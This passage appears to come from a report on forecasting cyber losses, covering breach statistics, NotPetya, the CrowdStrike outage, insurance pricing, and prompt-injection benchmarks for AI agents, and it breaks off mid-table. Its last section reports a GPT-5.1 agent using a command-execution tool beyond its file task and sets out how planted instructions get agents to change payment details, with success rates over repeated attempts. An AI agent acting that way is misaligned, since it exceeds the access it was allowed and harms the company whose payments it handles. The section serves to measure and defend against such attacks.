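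The median loss is $83,000 in Verizon's claims data and $603,000 in Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2025), which uses public records from the former Advisen database. A likely reason for the difference is that claims can include small losses that never become public, such as a $50,000 fraud at a small firm. An analyst who used the higher median in a FAIR model instead of the lower one would make the typical loss about seven times as large.

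Recent years also look safer than they were, because many incidents become public late. Cyentia's public records showed an apparent sharp fall in incidents at the end of 2024, but a service that tracks news reports found more than 3,500 in that quarter, enough to make up the difference. Eling and colleagues corrected for such delays and found that incidents rose much faster than the raw data showed.

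### How large the largest losses are

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 breaches, mainly in the United States, from 2000 to 2008. Above about 70,000 records, breach sizes followed a power law: the probability that a breach involved at least V records was proportional to 1/V^0.7. Multiplying V by ten therefore divides this probability by only about five (10^0.7 ≈ 5).

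Larger breaches are rarer, but their size grows faster than their frequency falls, so the few largest account for most of the total. A distribution like this has an infinite average. Real breaches are limited in size because only so many people have records to lose, but the average of any list of them keeps jumping as larger ones are added.

Edwards and colleagues instead found that a log-normal distribution fitted breach sizes best, meaning that the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve. They used a skewed version for accidental breaches. A log-normal distribution also has a long upper tail, but its average is finite.

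| Source | Period | Typical event | Large events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | 2000–2008 | Not modelled | Largest: over 90 million records |
| Edwards and colleagues | 2005–2015 | Median: 383 records if accidental, 3,141 if malicious | Largest: 130 million records |
| Cyentia Institute | 2015–2024 | Median: $603,000 | Top 5%: above $32 million |
| Verizon | 2019–2025 | Median: $83,000 | Top 2.5%: above $5 million |

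The average loss in Cyentia's data is $14 million, 23 times the median. Verizon reports medians because it rightly thinks they give a truer picture of a typical incident, and it says only that its average is in the seven figures. But a company setting aside money for a year's losses also needs the average.

Eling and Wirfs (2019), in *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, separate "cyber risks of daily life" from "extreme cyber risks". They use the peaks-over-threshold method, which models losses above a chosen amount separately from smaller ones. This stops thousands of small losses from determining the shape of the tail, but it leaves few events for estimating it.

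### Why an average of a few years misleads

Suppose a fictional company has ten incidents a year, with these possible costs:

| Cost of an incident | Probability | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 80% | $8,000 |
| $100,000 | 16% | $16,000 |
| $1 million | 3.2% | $32,000 |
| $10 million | 0.64% | $64,000 |
| $100 million | 0.16% | $160,000 |

Suppose a company's incidents become four or five times rarer with each tenfold increase in cost, roughly as in the breaches Maillart and Sornette studied, and their true average cost is $280,000. More than half of that average comes from $100 million incidents, which the company should expect about once in 60 years.

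The company doesn't know these probabilities, so it averages its last five years of records, or 50 incidents:

| Largest loss in the records | Chance | Average cost of an incident |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million or less | 67% | About $56,000 |
| $10 million | 25% | About $255,000 or more |
| $100 million | 8% | More than $2 million |

The company's estimate has a two-in-three chance of being about a fifth of the true average. If a $100 million loss occurs in the five years, the estimate will be at least seven times too high. Even 20 years of records have a 73% chance of containing no $100 million loss. The median is much easier to estimate, because it will be $10,000 in almost any year's records.

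Running a Monte Carlo simulation doesn't solve this, because the simulated years contain only losses that the analyst's chosen distribution allows.

### A breach forecast put to the test

Edwards and colleagues published forecasts that others can check. They used data on breaches up to September 2015 to simulate the next three years. They estimated a 25.7% chance of a US breach larger than the one at the health insurer Anthem, which exposed 80 million records.

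In 2017 Yahoo revealed that a 2013 breach had affected nearly 3 billion accounts. Under the model, a breach of more than 80 million records had a 26% chance, so the occurrence of one is weak evidence against the model. The breach's size is stronger evidence, because the published parameters imply only about a 0.3% chance of a breach of 3 billion records in those three years.

The estimated chance of a very large breach depends heavily on the choice of distribution. If a breach exposes at least 80 million records, the chance that it reaches 3 billion is about 1% under the log-normal model and 8% under Maillart and Sornette's power law. Edwards and colleagues write that the two are indistinguishable in the tail of the recorded data, so forecasters could not have used past breaches to choose between them.

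Converting the number of breached records into dollars adds more uncertainty. Edwards and colleagues' simulated breaches would cost up to $179 billion over three years at a flat $201 per record, but at most $19.9 billion under a formula in which the cost per record falls as breaches get larger.

The forecast also assumed that breaches would continue at the same rate, since Edwards and colleagues had found no trend in their number or size. Cyentia's data show a similar plateau from 2013 to about 2019. Incidents then rose quickly, to about 3,000 a quarter in 2024. Cyentia attributes much of the rise to ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's computers and demand payment. The Clearinghouse sorted breaches into seven kinds, including lost laptops, hacking and payment card fraud, but had no category for ransomware, so a model fitted to those breaches could not forecast ransomware attacks.

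Researchers disagree about whether cyber incidents have become more expensive. Cyentia estimates that the median inflation-adjusted cost rose 15-fold between 2008 and 2024. Eling and colleagues used an earlier version of the same database and found no significant change in severity, because a growing number of small losses kept the overall distribution from rising. The median claim in Verizon's data rose by 80% between 2019 and 2024, while consumer prices rose by about 23%. An analyst who extrapolates from past costs could therefore justify almost any forecast, from no growth to a very steep rise.

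### NotPetya

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware spread by itself from computer to computer and made their data unusable. It entered through an update to Ukrainian tax software and disabled the networks of multinational companies. A White House assessment put the total damage at more than $10 billion. Insurance Business' *The US$50 billion claim keeping insurers awake* puts the insurance industry's loss at more than $3 billion. In Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020), which covers 103 extreme events from 2015 to 2019, NotPetya alone accounts for $3.5 billion, nearly 20% of all recorded losses.

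NotPetya spread itself between computers, as Code Red had done between web servers in 2001. But the models of data breaches could not have estimated NotPetya's cost, because it destroyed data instead of exposing it and so would have counted as a breach of zero records.

Insurers also overlooked the policies that produced most of the insured losses from NotPetya. These policies provided silent cover, meaning that they neither named nor excluded cyberattacks. An insurer could have modelled its dedicated cyber policies perfectly and still missed most of its NotPetya claims.

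The frequency of cyberattacks as large as NotPetya remains almost unknown. The Loop, a political science blog, describes NotPetya as much bigger than any other cyberattack of the past decade, although it questions whether NotPetya was the costliest ever. If the true rate is constant, one such attack in ten years is consistent, at the 95% confidence level, with anything from one every two years to one every 400 years. A loss model needs a single rate or a narrow range, and neither can be estimated from this record.

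### The CrowdStrike outage

On July 19, 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike, rather than an attack, crashed Windows computers around the world. According to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*, the outage insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies other than Microsoft lost $5.4 billion, including $1.94 billion in healthcare. Parametrix expected insurance to cover 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion.

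The share was low for several reasons. Guy Carpenter's *Unveiling the Global Impact of CrowdStrike Event* (2024) explains that cyber policies typically cover lost business only after a waiting period of 4 to 12 hours, and many companies recovered quickly. Fortune (2024) reported that Guy Carpenter, a reinsurance broker, also expected the lack of an attacker to limit cover, since some policies exclude accidental failures. Artemis, a reinsurance news service, pointed to large deductibles and low policy limits.

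Several firms estimated the insured loss from the CrowdStrike outage within weeks. Guy Carpenter published its own estimate alongside one from the modelling firm Guidewire Cyence. *Coalition puts CrowdStrike industry loss at $960mn or under* (Day, 2024) reported an estimate from the insurer Coalition. CyberCube, another modelling firm, announced its own estimate.

| Firm | Estimated insured loss | Scope, where stated |
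|---|---|---|
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Fortune 500 except Microsoft |
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Standalone cyber policies worldwide |
| Guidewire Cyence | $1 billion to $3 billion | |
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | |
| Coalition | At most $960 million, perhaps under $300 million | US cyber policyholders |

The estimates differ partly because they vary in scope, and partly because the modellers made different assumptions about who had cover and how long they were offline. The ranges from Guy Carpenter and Guidewire Cyence have only one value in common, $1 billion. All these firms already knew the cause and the date, which a real forecast would also have had to predict.

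Accounts of what insurers later paid are too vague to show which forecast was closest. Nearly a year after the outage, Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on* reported that industry sources called the financial impact negligible. Insurance Business still gives a range, starting at several hundred million dollars. These accounts fit the lower estimates better than the $3 billion at the top of Guidewire Cyence's range, which was about 19% of a year's cyber premiums and so hardly negligible, but they do not show whether $400 million or $1 billion was closer.

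Modellers had foreseen that a failure at one company could disrupt many others. CyberCube had already identified companies that many others depend on, which it called single points of failure, and S&P Global reported that CrowdStrike's customers included many of them. But the industry seems to have prepared mainly for attacks. PERILS (2024), which runs an index of large US cyber losses with the insurers' data group CyberAcuView, added accidental events to the index only in September 2024, two months after the CrowdStrike outage.

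The frequency of such losses is harder to judge. CyberCube said insurers should expect a loss of this size every two to six years, but also that this one might be the largest single loss in 20 years of dedicated cyber insurance. Even at one every six years, insurers should have seen about three in that time. The market was much smaller for most of those 20 years, however, so the same outage would have cost insurers less. CyberCube's estimate may be right for today's market, but the market has not been this large for long enough to test it.

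### What scenario models are for

Modelling firms can reply that they do not try to predict when a disaster will happen. Insurers use scenarios to decide how much cover to sell and how much capital to hold to survive a similar event. Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024) quotes CyberCube as saying that losses from the outage did not come close to those for which leading insurers hold capital.

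The record partly supports this defence, since insurers evidently had enough capital for a loss of this size. The insurer Beazley kept its profitability guidance after the outage, and the rating agency Fitch expected no major financial impact on the industry. Artemis did not expect losses on catastrophe bonds, which pass insurers' largest losses to investors.

But capital set aside for a $20 billion disaster will cover a $1 billion one whether or not the $20 billion estimate is accurate, so the CrowdStrike outage did not test the extreme scenarios. NotPetya is more awkward for the modellers, because most of its insured losses fell on policies that did not mention cyber risk, and a scenario for dedicated cyber policies puts no upper limit on those losses.

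The defence is also of limited use to a company that wants to give an agent more autonomy. A scenario can show that the company could survive a $5 million fraud, but the company also needs to know how much the new permissions would increase the chance of that fraud.

### Which parts of a loss model have worked

Records from conventional IT have been most reliable for estimating the size of frequent, moderate losses. One example is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as a supplier and persuade staff to change the bank account on an invoice. For years, Verizon had used incident data to report a median direct loss of about $50,000. The insurance claims later showed a median total cost in the mid-$50,000s, and that median changed little between 2019 and 2024. Verizon explains that the value of the invoice limits what criminals can steal at once, although a few claims reached $10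 million.

In these claims, people fell for the same fraud that threatens the fictional invoice assistant. The company could reasonably start from the claims to estimate the cost of one fraud, then adjust for its own payment limit. The claims do not show how often an assistant would accept a false invoice, or how many it would pay before anyone noticed.

Loss models have done much worse with rare failures that many companies share. Incidents involving faulty or malicious software from a supplier make up only 2% of Verizon's claims, but the top 2.5% of them cost more than $100 million each. Those figures are too low, because the losses reached the policies' limits. Insurers' data are therefore least complete for the largest losses, which affect the average most. Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2021) covers the 50 largest incidents that affected several organizations.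 Insiders or third parties caused or contributed to 34 of them, and those 34 accounted for 99% of the recorded losses. Cyentia found that these incidents usually spread through trusted access or shared data, not through malicious partners, so companies often cannot avoid such losses by choosing honest partners.

The other major weakness of loss forecasts has been their failure to anticipate new criminal business models, such as ransomware. Fraud against AI agents could combine both problems, because criminals are still learning how to profit from it and many companies' agents run on the same few AI models.

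## How cyber insurance was priced and how the prices held up

Insurers set the price of a cyber policy before they know what its claims will cost, so premiums reflect loss forecasts that companies backed with their own capital. US insurers report their premiums and claims to regulators every year, which lets anyone compare the prices with the losses that followed.

### How insurers build a premium

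An insurer starts with the claims it expects to pay. Suppose 1% of mid-sized companies claim each year and the insurer pays an average of $300,000 on each claim, or $3,000 for each company it covers. It then adds loadings, which pay for everything other than claims. (All figures in this example are invented.)

| Part of the premium | Amount |
|---|---|
| Expected claims | $3,000 |
| Expenses, such as brokers' commission | $1,000 |
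| Capital and profit | $1,000 |
| Premium | $5,000 |

The loss ratio is an insurer's claims cost divided by the premiums it earned. If the forecast is right, policies like this one will average a loss ratio of 60%.

The loading for capital pays investors whose money would cover a disaster. CyberCube's *Projecting Cyber Insurance Growth* estimates that US insurers needed about $20 billion of capital in 2023 to support $8 billion of stand-alone cyber premiums, enough to survive a year of losses expected only once in 250 years. That is $2.50 of capital for each dollar of premium. If investors want an 8% annual return on that capital, it takes 20 cents of every premium dollar, as in the example.

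The $5,000 is a base rate for companies of a certain revenue and industry, with a limit of $1 million (the most the insurer will pay) and a $10,000 deductible. The insurer multiplies this base rate by factors for the individual customer. A $2 million limit might multiply the price by 1.5, while a $50,000 deductible and good security controls might each multiply it by 0.9. The premium would then be $5,000 × 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = $6,075.

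### What insurers told their regulators

Many US insurers must file their policies and pricing formulas with state regulators. *Content analysis of cyber insurance policies* (Romanosky, Ablon and colleagues, 2019) examined 235 filings from New York, Pennsylvania and California, dated 2007 to 2017. Of these, 69 contained a distinct pricing formula, and 56 explained how the insurer arrived at its rates.

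Nineteen of the 69 formulas used a flat rate, regardless of the customer's size or security. In slides on the same study, Romanosky and colleagues give an example aimed at small businesses. The insurer put the chance of a computer attack at 0.20% a year and the cost at $49,800, for an expected loss of $99.60. It set aside 35% of the premium for other costs and profit, so it charged $153. The insurer calculated the expected loss as FAIR does, but with single numbers instead of ranges.

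The other 50 formulas started from a base rate, and 39 of them also used answers to security questions. In the examples on the slides, a construction firm's industry factor is 0.85 and a healthcare provider's is 1.20. An applicant with an up-to-date written security policy gets a factor of 0.80 to 0.90, and one with no policy gets 1.10 to 1.20. The best answer lowers the price by at most a third compared with the worst, and it shows only that a policy exists. In their questionnaires, insurers asked far more about the data a company held than about its technology. Romanosky and colleagues concluded that insurers collected only rudimentary information about an applicant's attack surface.

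Many insurers told regulators that they had too little data to calculate rates in the usual way. One had "not experienced any claims over the past three years". Some insurers bought estimates or pieced them together from surveys. Others adapted rates from different lines of insurance. One took its loss trend from ten years of fiduciary liability claims, which arise when people such as pension trustees mismanage other people's money. Several based their rates on competitors' rates, which the slides describe as guesses.

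Industry professionals told the researchers that copying competitors is common and appropriate, and it is a sensible way for a new insurer to avoid an absurd price. But when insurers copy each other, ten similar prices may reflect only one or two independent estimates of the risk.

The filings are old, and insurers have since gathered data on many more claims. The filings also cover only part of the market, because surplus lines insurers don't have to file their rates in this way. Those insurers now collect nearly two-thirds of US cyber premiums, according to Insurance Journal's *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium* (2026).

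### Working backwards from prices to losses

If premiums reflect expected claims, an outsider should be able to infer an insurer's forecast of claims from its prices. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021) tried this in *The County Fair Cyber Loss Distribution*, using pricing formulas that 26 insurers had filed in California. They calculated 6,828 prices for a hypothetical retailer with $50 million of revenue, varying the limit and the deductible.

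Their method uses the extra cost of a higher limit. In one filing, the retailer pays $4,964 for a $1 million limit, and raising the limit to $2 million adds 13%, or about $655. If the price equals expected claims, the insurer expects to pay an average of $655 a year out of the second million. That is equivalent to roughly a 1-in-1,500 chance each year of a loss that uses all of it. Woods and colleagues searched for the loss distribution that best reproduced each insurer's prices, then averaged the 26 distributions.

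The average implies that the retailer should expect to lose $428,000 a year from cyber liability. However, 54% of that comes from losses of between $1 billion and $10 billion, which are implausible for a retailer of this size. This part of the estimate comes from the prices of a single insurer, which offered no more than $5 million of cover. Including its prices more than doubled the estimate. That insurer would pay the same on a loss of $6 million as on one of $6 billion, so its prices contain almost no information about which is more likely.

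The insurers' base premiums for ordinary cyber liability cover, usually with a $1 million limit, also varied widely, from $1,196 to $21,084, partly because the policies differed. Each insurer's prices depended most on the customer's size. Some insurers charged their largest customers 100 times as much as their smallest, while underwriters (the staff who assess applicants) could often adjust the price for a given characteristic only by a factor of 0.75 to 1.25. Gallagher Re's finding that revenue best predicts claims supports pricing by size, but two firms with the same revenue could then pay similar premiums despite very different security.

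Insurance against fraudulent wire transfers, a risk close to the one the fictional invoice assistant faces, cost an average of $730 a year. Verizon's median cost for business email compromise is in the mid-$50,000s, so that premium would cover about one such claim every 75 years, with nothing left for expenses. The price may have been reasonable for firms whose staff made the payments, but in the FAIR example the assistant at stage D pays out on four frauds a year.

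### The ransomware surge

The surge in ransomware from 2019 to 2021 was the first severe test of these prices. *The Most Undervalued Asset in Insurance* recounts that ransom demands mostly stayed below $20,000 until the autumn of 2019, when they began to climb steeply. Stand-alone cyber policies had averaged a loss ratio of 42% in the five years before 2020, according to the rating agency Fitch in Carrier Management (2021). The ratio rose by 13 percentage points in 2019 and by another 26 in 2020, to 73%.

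The table covers both stand-alone policies and cyber cover sold with other insurance. The premiums and policy counts come from the 2021 and 2025 editions of the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), which represents US state regulators. The loss ratios for 2019 and 2020 are the NAIC's averages for the 20 largest insurers. Those for 2021 and 2022 are from the broker Aon, reported in Ayers (2023), *US Cyber Loss Ratios Returned to 2019 Levels in 2022*, and the 2023 figure is from Aon's *2023 U.S. Cyber Market Update*. The last two loss ratios are from AM Best, a rating agency for insurers, reported in Mixides (2026), *AM Best reports split in US cyber insurance market*.

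| Year | Loss ratio | Average premium per policy |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 45% | $682 |
| 2020 | 67% | $685 |
| 2021 | 67% | $1,288 |
| 2022 | 45% | $1,856 |
| 2023 | 42% | $1,659 |
| 2024 | 49% | $1,621 |
| 2025 | 53% | Not available |

In 2020 the loss ratio jumped by 22 percentage points while the average premium rose by less than 1%. Larger claims seem to have caused most of the jump. The average claim rose from $48,709 in 2019 to $74,354 in 2020, according to Aon's figures in *Number of US Cyber Insurers, Premiums, and Loss Ratio Grew in 2020*. Prices followed losses rather than predicting them. Brokers reported price rises of 10% to 30% in the last quarter of 2020, about a year after ransom demands began to climb.

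The average premium is only a rough measure of price. Many of the policies are cheap additions to other insurance, so a change in the mix of policies can move the average. The average also counts a policy's whole premium in the year of sale, whereas Aon counts the premium as the insurer earns it over the life of the policy. *US Cyber Insurers Saw Improved Performance in 2021 as Loss Ratio Drops* reports that Aon found a rise of only 25% in 2021 for stand-alone policies, but both measures show the same delay.

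The worst results came from policies that insurers had sold before they reacted. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Market Hardens* projected that claims on cyber policies at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, would eventually total 37% of premiums for policies sold in 2015 and 129% for those sold in 2019, even before expenses.

Insurers then changed their coverage as well as their prices. NAIC's *Report on the Cyber Insurance Market* (2024) describes higher deductibles and new sub-limits, which cap the payment for one kind of loss below the policy's overall limit. In some industries, insurers cut the overall limit from $10 million to $5 million. In the formula on Romanosky and colleagues' slides, a $10 million limit costs 1.6 times as much as a $5 million one. By that formula, a customer who paid the same premium after this cut in effect had a 60% price rise.

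By 2022 the loss ratio was back to 45%, apparently because customers paid more while the total cost of claims hardly changed. Multiplying the loss ratio by premiums gives claims of about $3.2 billion in 2021 and $3.3 billion in 2022, though these figures are approximate because insurers calculate the ratio from earned premiums. The lower ratio is therefore weak evidence that cyber risk had fallen. Claims might have risen if insurers hadn't demanded tighter terms and better security, but we can't tell from these totals by how much.

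### Falling prices, rising claims

Prices then fell. The NAIC cites an estimate by the broker Howden that global cyber insurance rates had dropped 22% from their peak in mid-2022. According to AM Best, US prices fell in the first quarter of 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row. Meanwhile, US claims rose by almost 40% in 2024, to nearly 50,000.

Insurers broadened their cover as prices fell, so the price of a given amount of protection dropped further than these rates did. S&P Global reported, for example, that after a cyberattack stopped production at the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover in 2025, insurers created products for small suppliers that lose sales when a large customer shuts down.

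A premium can fall while the expected loss rises. Suppose that in the year after the earlier example, expected claims go up by 10% but competition forces the insurer to accept a much smaller return:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $3,000 | $3,300 |
| Expenses | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Capital and profit | $1,000 | $200 |
| Premium | $5,000 | $4,500 |

The customer sees a 10% price cut and might conclude that its security has improved.

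Competition and plentiful capital seem to explain much of the real fall. Cybersecurity Dive quotes AM Best saying that the drop in total US premiums in 2024 was "driven more by pricing changes than any changes in [risk] exposure". Prices also fell for other kinds of insurance. *Global Commercial Insurance Rates Extend Decline in Q2 2026* (2026) reports that commercial insurance rates as a whole fell 6% in that quarter and property rates fell 12%. A company's cyber premium can therefore drop because investors have put more money into insurance, even if its cyber risk has not fallen.

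Uncertainty also affects the price. An insurer facing a new risk may add a few hundred dollars to each premium in case its estimate is too low, then remove the extra charge once it has seen some claims. The price then falls even though the risk hasn't changed. Woods and colleagues point out that an insurer may instead deliberately charge too little at first, to attract customers and learn from their claims.

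Insurers have a reasonable defence of the recent price cuts. Their claims and expenses together averaged 70% of premiums, according to Howden, so prices had room to fall. S&P Global reported in July 2026 that insurers still considered prices adequate, and a broker at Marsh said prices remained above their pre-2019 levels. Some losses have also shrunk. The average ransom paid by Aon's US clients fell 77% from 2023 to 2024.

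The rising loss ratio doesn't prove that risk has grown, either. If claims stayed the same, a 22% price cut would raise the loss ratio from 42% to 54%, close to the US figure for 2025. The comparison is loose, because Howden's figure is global and claims did change. But loss ratios depend on prices as much as on losses, so they are a poor measure of changes in risk.

Analysts disagree about where prices are heading. Christopher Graham of AM Best said in June 2026 that the price decline was accelerating. In *Soft Market, Hard Reality*, S&P Global Ratings sees it slowing in the United States and thinks a gradual return to higher prices is more likely than a period of losses followed by sharp increases, as in 2021. Recent loss ratios may get worse, because claims by third parties, such as customers whose data leaked, are rising and take longer to settle.

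### How well insurers correct their mistakes

Insurers recovered from the ransomware surge within about two years. The NAIC attributes the recovery to a combination of rate increases, tighter terms and better security among customers. Most cyber policies last a year, so an insurer can see from its own claims when its price or terms need to change and can change them at the next renewal. Few companies that use FAIR get such regular feedback on their estimates.

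Insurers have also improved how they choose customers. The NAIC noted in 2021 that underwriters were starting to scan applicants' networks. Studies by Marsh, Coalition and Gallagher Re link hardening, prompt patching and other controls to fewer claims, which is evidence that insurers can tell safer firms from riskier ones. But these studies don't test pricing directly, which would require comparing each firm's premium with its later claims.

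Results for individual insurers might show which ones select customers well. In 2024 the loss ratios of the 20 largest US cyber insurers ranged from 9% to 96%. Hartford's was 25% in 2020, 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. This steady record could reflect good selection, high prices or a safer kind of customer. Travelers' loss ratios in the same years were 86%, 22% and 54%, so a single good year is weak evidence that an insurer selects customers well.

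The think tank FDD (2026) is sceptical about insurers' control requirements because insurers rely heavily on what applicants say about their own security, which changes constantly and which applicants may overstate. FDD also argues that insurers have not used the claims process to hold customers to their promises, perhaps because they fear losing business or losing in court. However, Insurance Thought Leadership's *Cyber Insurance Exclusions to Expect in 2026* cites an Allianz finding that insurers now deny claims over missing controls such as multi-factor authentication.

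Scans avoid the problem of false answers but cover only what is visible from the internet. A scan can find an unpatched server, but it can't show whether an invoice assistant needs approval to pay $10,000. An insurer could ask about this in a questionnaire, but the company might remove the approval requirement after it buys the policy. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* notes that insurers sometimes resolve incidents without a formal claim, so fewer claims don't necessarily mean fewer incidents.

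### When a premium could measure an agent's risk

A premium can measure the risk an agent adds only if the insurer prices the agent's permissions. If the insurer's formula has no factor for payment limits or approvals, the company will pay the same premium at stages C and D, however different the risks are.

The insurer would also need many comparable policies to set that factor from experience. If 1% of companies with a stage C assistant and 1.5% of those with a stage D assistant claim each year, an insurer with 1,000 policies of each kind should expect 10 claims from the first group and 15 from the second. (These rates are plausible, since there was about one claim for every 90 US cyber policies in 2024.) But by chance, the stage D group would have no more claims than the stage C group in nearly one year out of five. With 10,000 policies of each kind, that would happen in only about one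 year in 1,000. Estimating the average cost of a claim would take longer, because a few very large claims account for so much of the total.

Those claims would have to be settled before conditions changed. Insurers that set prices in 2019 had several years of cyber claims, but within months ransomware made those claims a poor guide to new losses. A company can replace the model behind its assistant or change the assistant's permissions at any time during a one-year policy. The claims an insurer receives next year may therefore come from agents that have since changed.

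Even with plentiful claims and stable conditions, a company with a $1 million policy limit could learn from its premium roughly how likely moderate frauds are, but almost nothing about its chance of losing $5 million.

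## Controlled tests of agents with different tools, permissions and approvals

Insurers may wait years for enough claims to show whether stage D of the fictional invoice assistant costs more than stage C. Researchers can compare agents much sooner by giving the same model the same tasks with different permissions. The experiments below don't produce a curve of risk against autonomy, which would show a company how much risk each step adds. Most compare two versions of an agent, and the one that comes closest to a curve compares five. They measure how often attacks succeed or agents misbehave, but not the resulting losses.

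### How an agent security test works

A typical test has five parts:

- **Tasks.** The agent gets ordinary work, such as entering a batch of invoices.
- **Tools.** The agent works with simulated email, accounts or websites, so its mistakes harm nobody.
- **Planted instructions.** Researchers hide an attacker's instructions in some of the material the agent reads.
- **A success criterion.** The researchers define what counts as a win for the attacker, for example a changed bank account number.
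- **A usefulness score.** This is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes. Without it, an agent that refused all work would look perfect.

AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al., 2024) is an early benchmark of this kind, and later researchers still use its measures. *RATION* (Du, Chaudhari et al., 2026) reports three of them. The attack success rate is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker achieves their goal. Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent finishes the user's task, and benign utility is the same share when nobody attacks. The first two don't have to add up to 100%, because in the same run an agent can enter an invoice correctly for the user and change the supplier's bank details for the attacker.

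A test's result can depend heavily on what researchers count as unsafe. In *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents*, Goel (2026) gave an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1 a task that only required reading and writing files. In four of ten runs, the agent also used a tool that can run any command on the computer. Goel counts those runs as unsafe because the agent went beyond its task, which gives a rate of 40%. No secrets leaked in any run, so counting only leaks would have given a rate of 0%.

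### Success rates on recent benchmarks

Du and colleagues, most of whom work at the AI company Perplexity, tested 13 existing defences and their own system, RATION, on four benchmarks. Two of these, AgentDojo and ASB, are established. AgentDyn has open-ended tasks in which the agent must change its plan as it learns more. DTap, from 2026, covers 14 fields of work, and an AI system writes its attacks instead of filling in fixed templates.

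The table shows the attack success rate, with benign utility in brackets. The tool filter defence restricts which tools the agent can use.

| Benchmark | No defence | Tool filter | RATION |
|---|---|---|---|
| DTap | 38.7% (80.7%) | 11.2% (29.0%) | 16.5% (80.4%) |
| AgentDyn | 53.7% (68.3%) | 0.0% (0.0%) | 1.4% (63.3%) |
| AgentDojo | 62.5% (86.0%) | 3.4% (34.5%) | 0.0% (83.6%) |
| ASB | 46.8% (77.8%) | 9.5% (56.8%) | 0.0% (80.0%) |

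On AgentDyn, the tool filter stopped every attack but also every legitimate task. On DTap, for every 100 tasks the agent completed under attack, there were 59 successful attacks with no defence, 41 with the tool filter and 24 with RATION. The tool filter appears to be the best of the three on raw rates, but much of its improvement comes from the agent doing less work. A company that needs a fixed number of invoices processed should therefore care more about the number of successful attacks per completed task than about the raw rates.

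The undefended rates in the first column are not typical of the best models, so they are a poor estimate of what a company using a newer model would face. Du and colleagues used GPT-5.4 on DTap and GPT-4.1 on the other three benchmarks. They chose models that could do the tasks but that attackers could still fool fairly often, which is sensible for comparing defences because a defence cannot show any benefit on an agent that never falls for an attack.

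Benchmark results also depend on the skill of whoever wrote the attacks. One response is to invite the public to write them, as in the large competition described by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Participants tried to plant instructions in material that agents process, such as emails, documents and code. The researchers come from the security firm Gray Swan AI, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and from American and British government institutes. Cooperation between rival developers is useful because success rates are hard to compare when each company uses its own attacks.

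### What repeated attempts do to a low rate

A criminal whose false invoice fails to fool an AI agent can send another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives the success rates of Gray Swan's strongest attacks on Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025: 4.7% for one attempt, 33.6% for ten and 63% for 100. Rivals such as Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1 did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%.

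The rate rises steeply, but less than it would if every attempt had the same independent chance of success. The table compares the measured rates with two simple models.

| Attempts | Measured | Every attempt has a 4.7% chance | Half the targets are immune, and attempts on the rest have a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 5% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 33% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | 50% |

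The last column is invented, but it fits the first two measurements well, which suggests that some targets fall after a few attempts and others survive 100. An analyst therefore cannot calculate the rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one. A company also cannot tell from an average over many targets which kind its own assistant is.

The agent's working environment matters at least as much as the number of attack attempts, so no single success rate could describe Claude Opus 4.6. In February 2026 results reported by VentureBeat, all 200 attempts against the model failed in a constrained coding environment, even without the extra safeguards that Anthropic adds around it. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended thinking switched on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6%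 of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

Comparing models over time is also difficult. Claude Opus 4.8 was released in May 2026. VentureBeat reported that in a coding environment, an adaptive attacker, which changes its approach after failures, succeeded on 7.03% of single attempts against it, or 2.09% with safeguards. Three months earlier, the success rate against Opus 4.6 in coding was 0%. The newer model may have been easier to fool, but the attacker may also have improved or the tasks may have changed.

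The share of attack attempts that succeed does not show in how many environments an attacker eventually succeeds. Anthropic tested agents that use a web browser against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Improved safeguards cut the success rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, while an older set had cut it only to 7.6%. Each figure comes from roughly 2,200 to 3,200 attempts, so chance alone should move the 1.4% by no more than about half a percentage point. But because the 1.4% is a share of attempts, it means an average of 1.4 successes per environment, which could have been spread across every environment or concentrated in a few.

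Prompt injection results from the second half of 2026 are much better. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, attackers failed against Claude Opus 5 in all 129 browser scenarios. In a more general Gray Swan test, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from early September, describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an external prompt injection benchmark. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card.

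This progress means that replacing an agent's model can change its risk as much as changing its permissions. But even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, zero successes would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%. At that rate, a company that received 200 hostile invoices a year would suffer four or five frauds. Prompt injection tests also cover only attacks by outsiders. A dishonest employee could give the assistant malicious instructions directly, and Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than the other models Anthropic tested as agents.

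### Removing tools and data

System cards compare models and environments but rarely show what happens when an owner changes one permission. Goel tested this on a small scale in four situations, with ten runs before and ten runs after a change in each, for 80 runs in total.

| Change | Unsafe runs before | Unsafe runs after |
|---|---|---|
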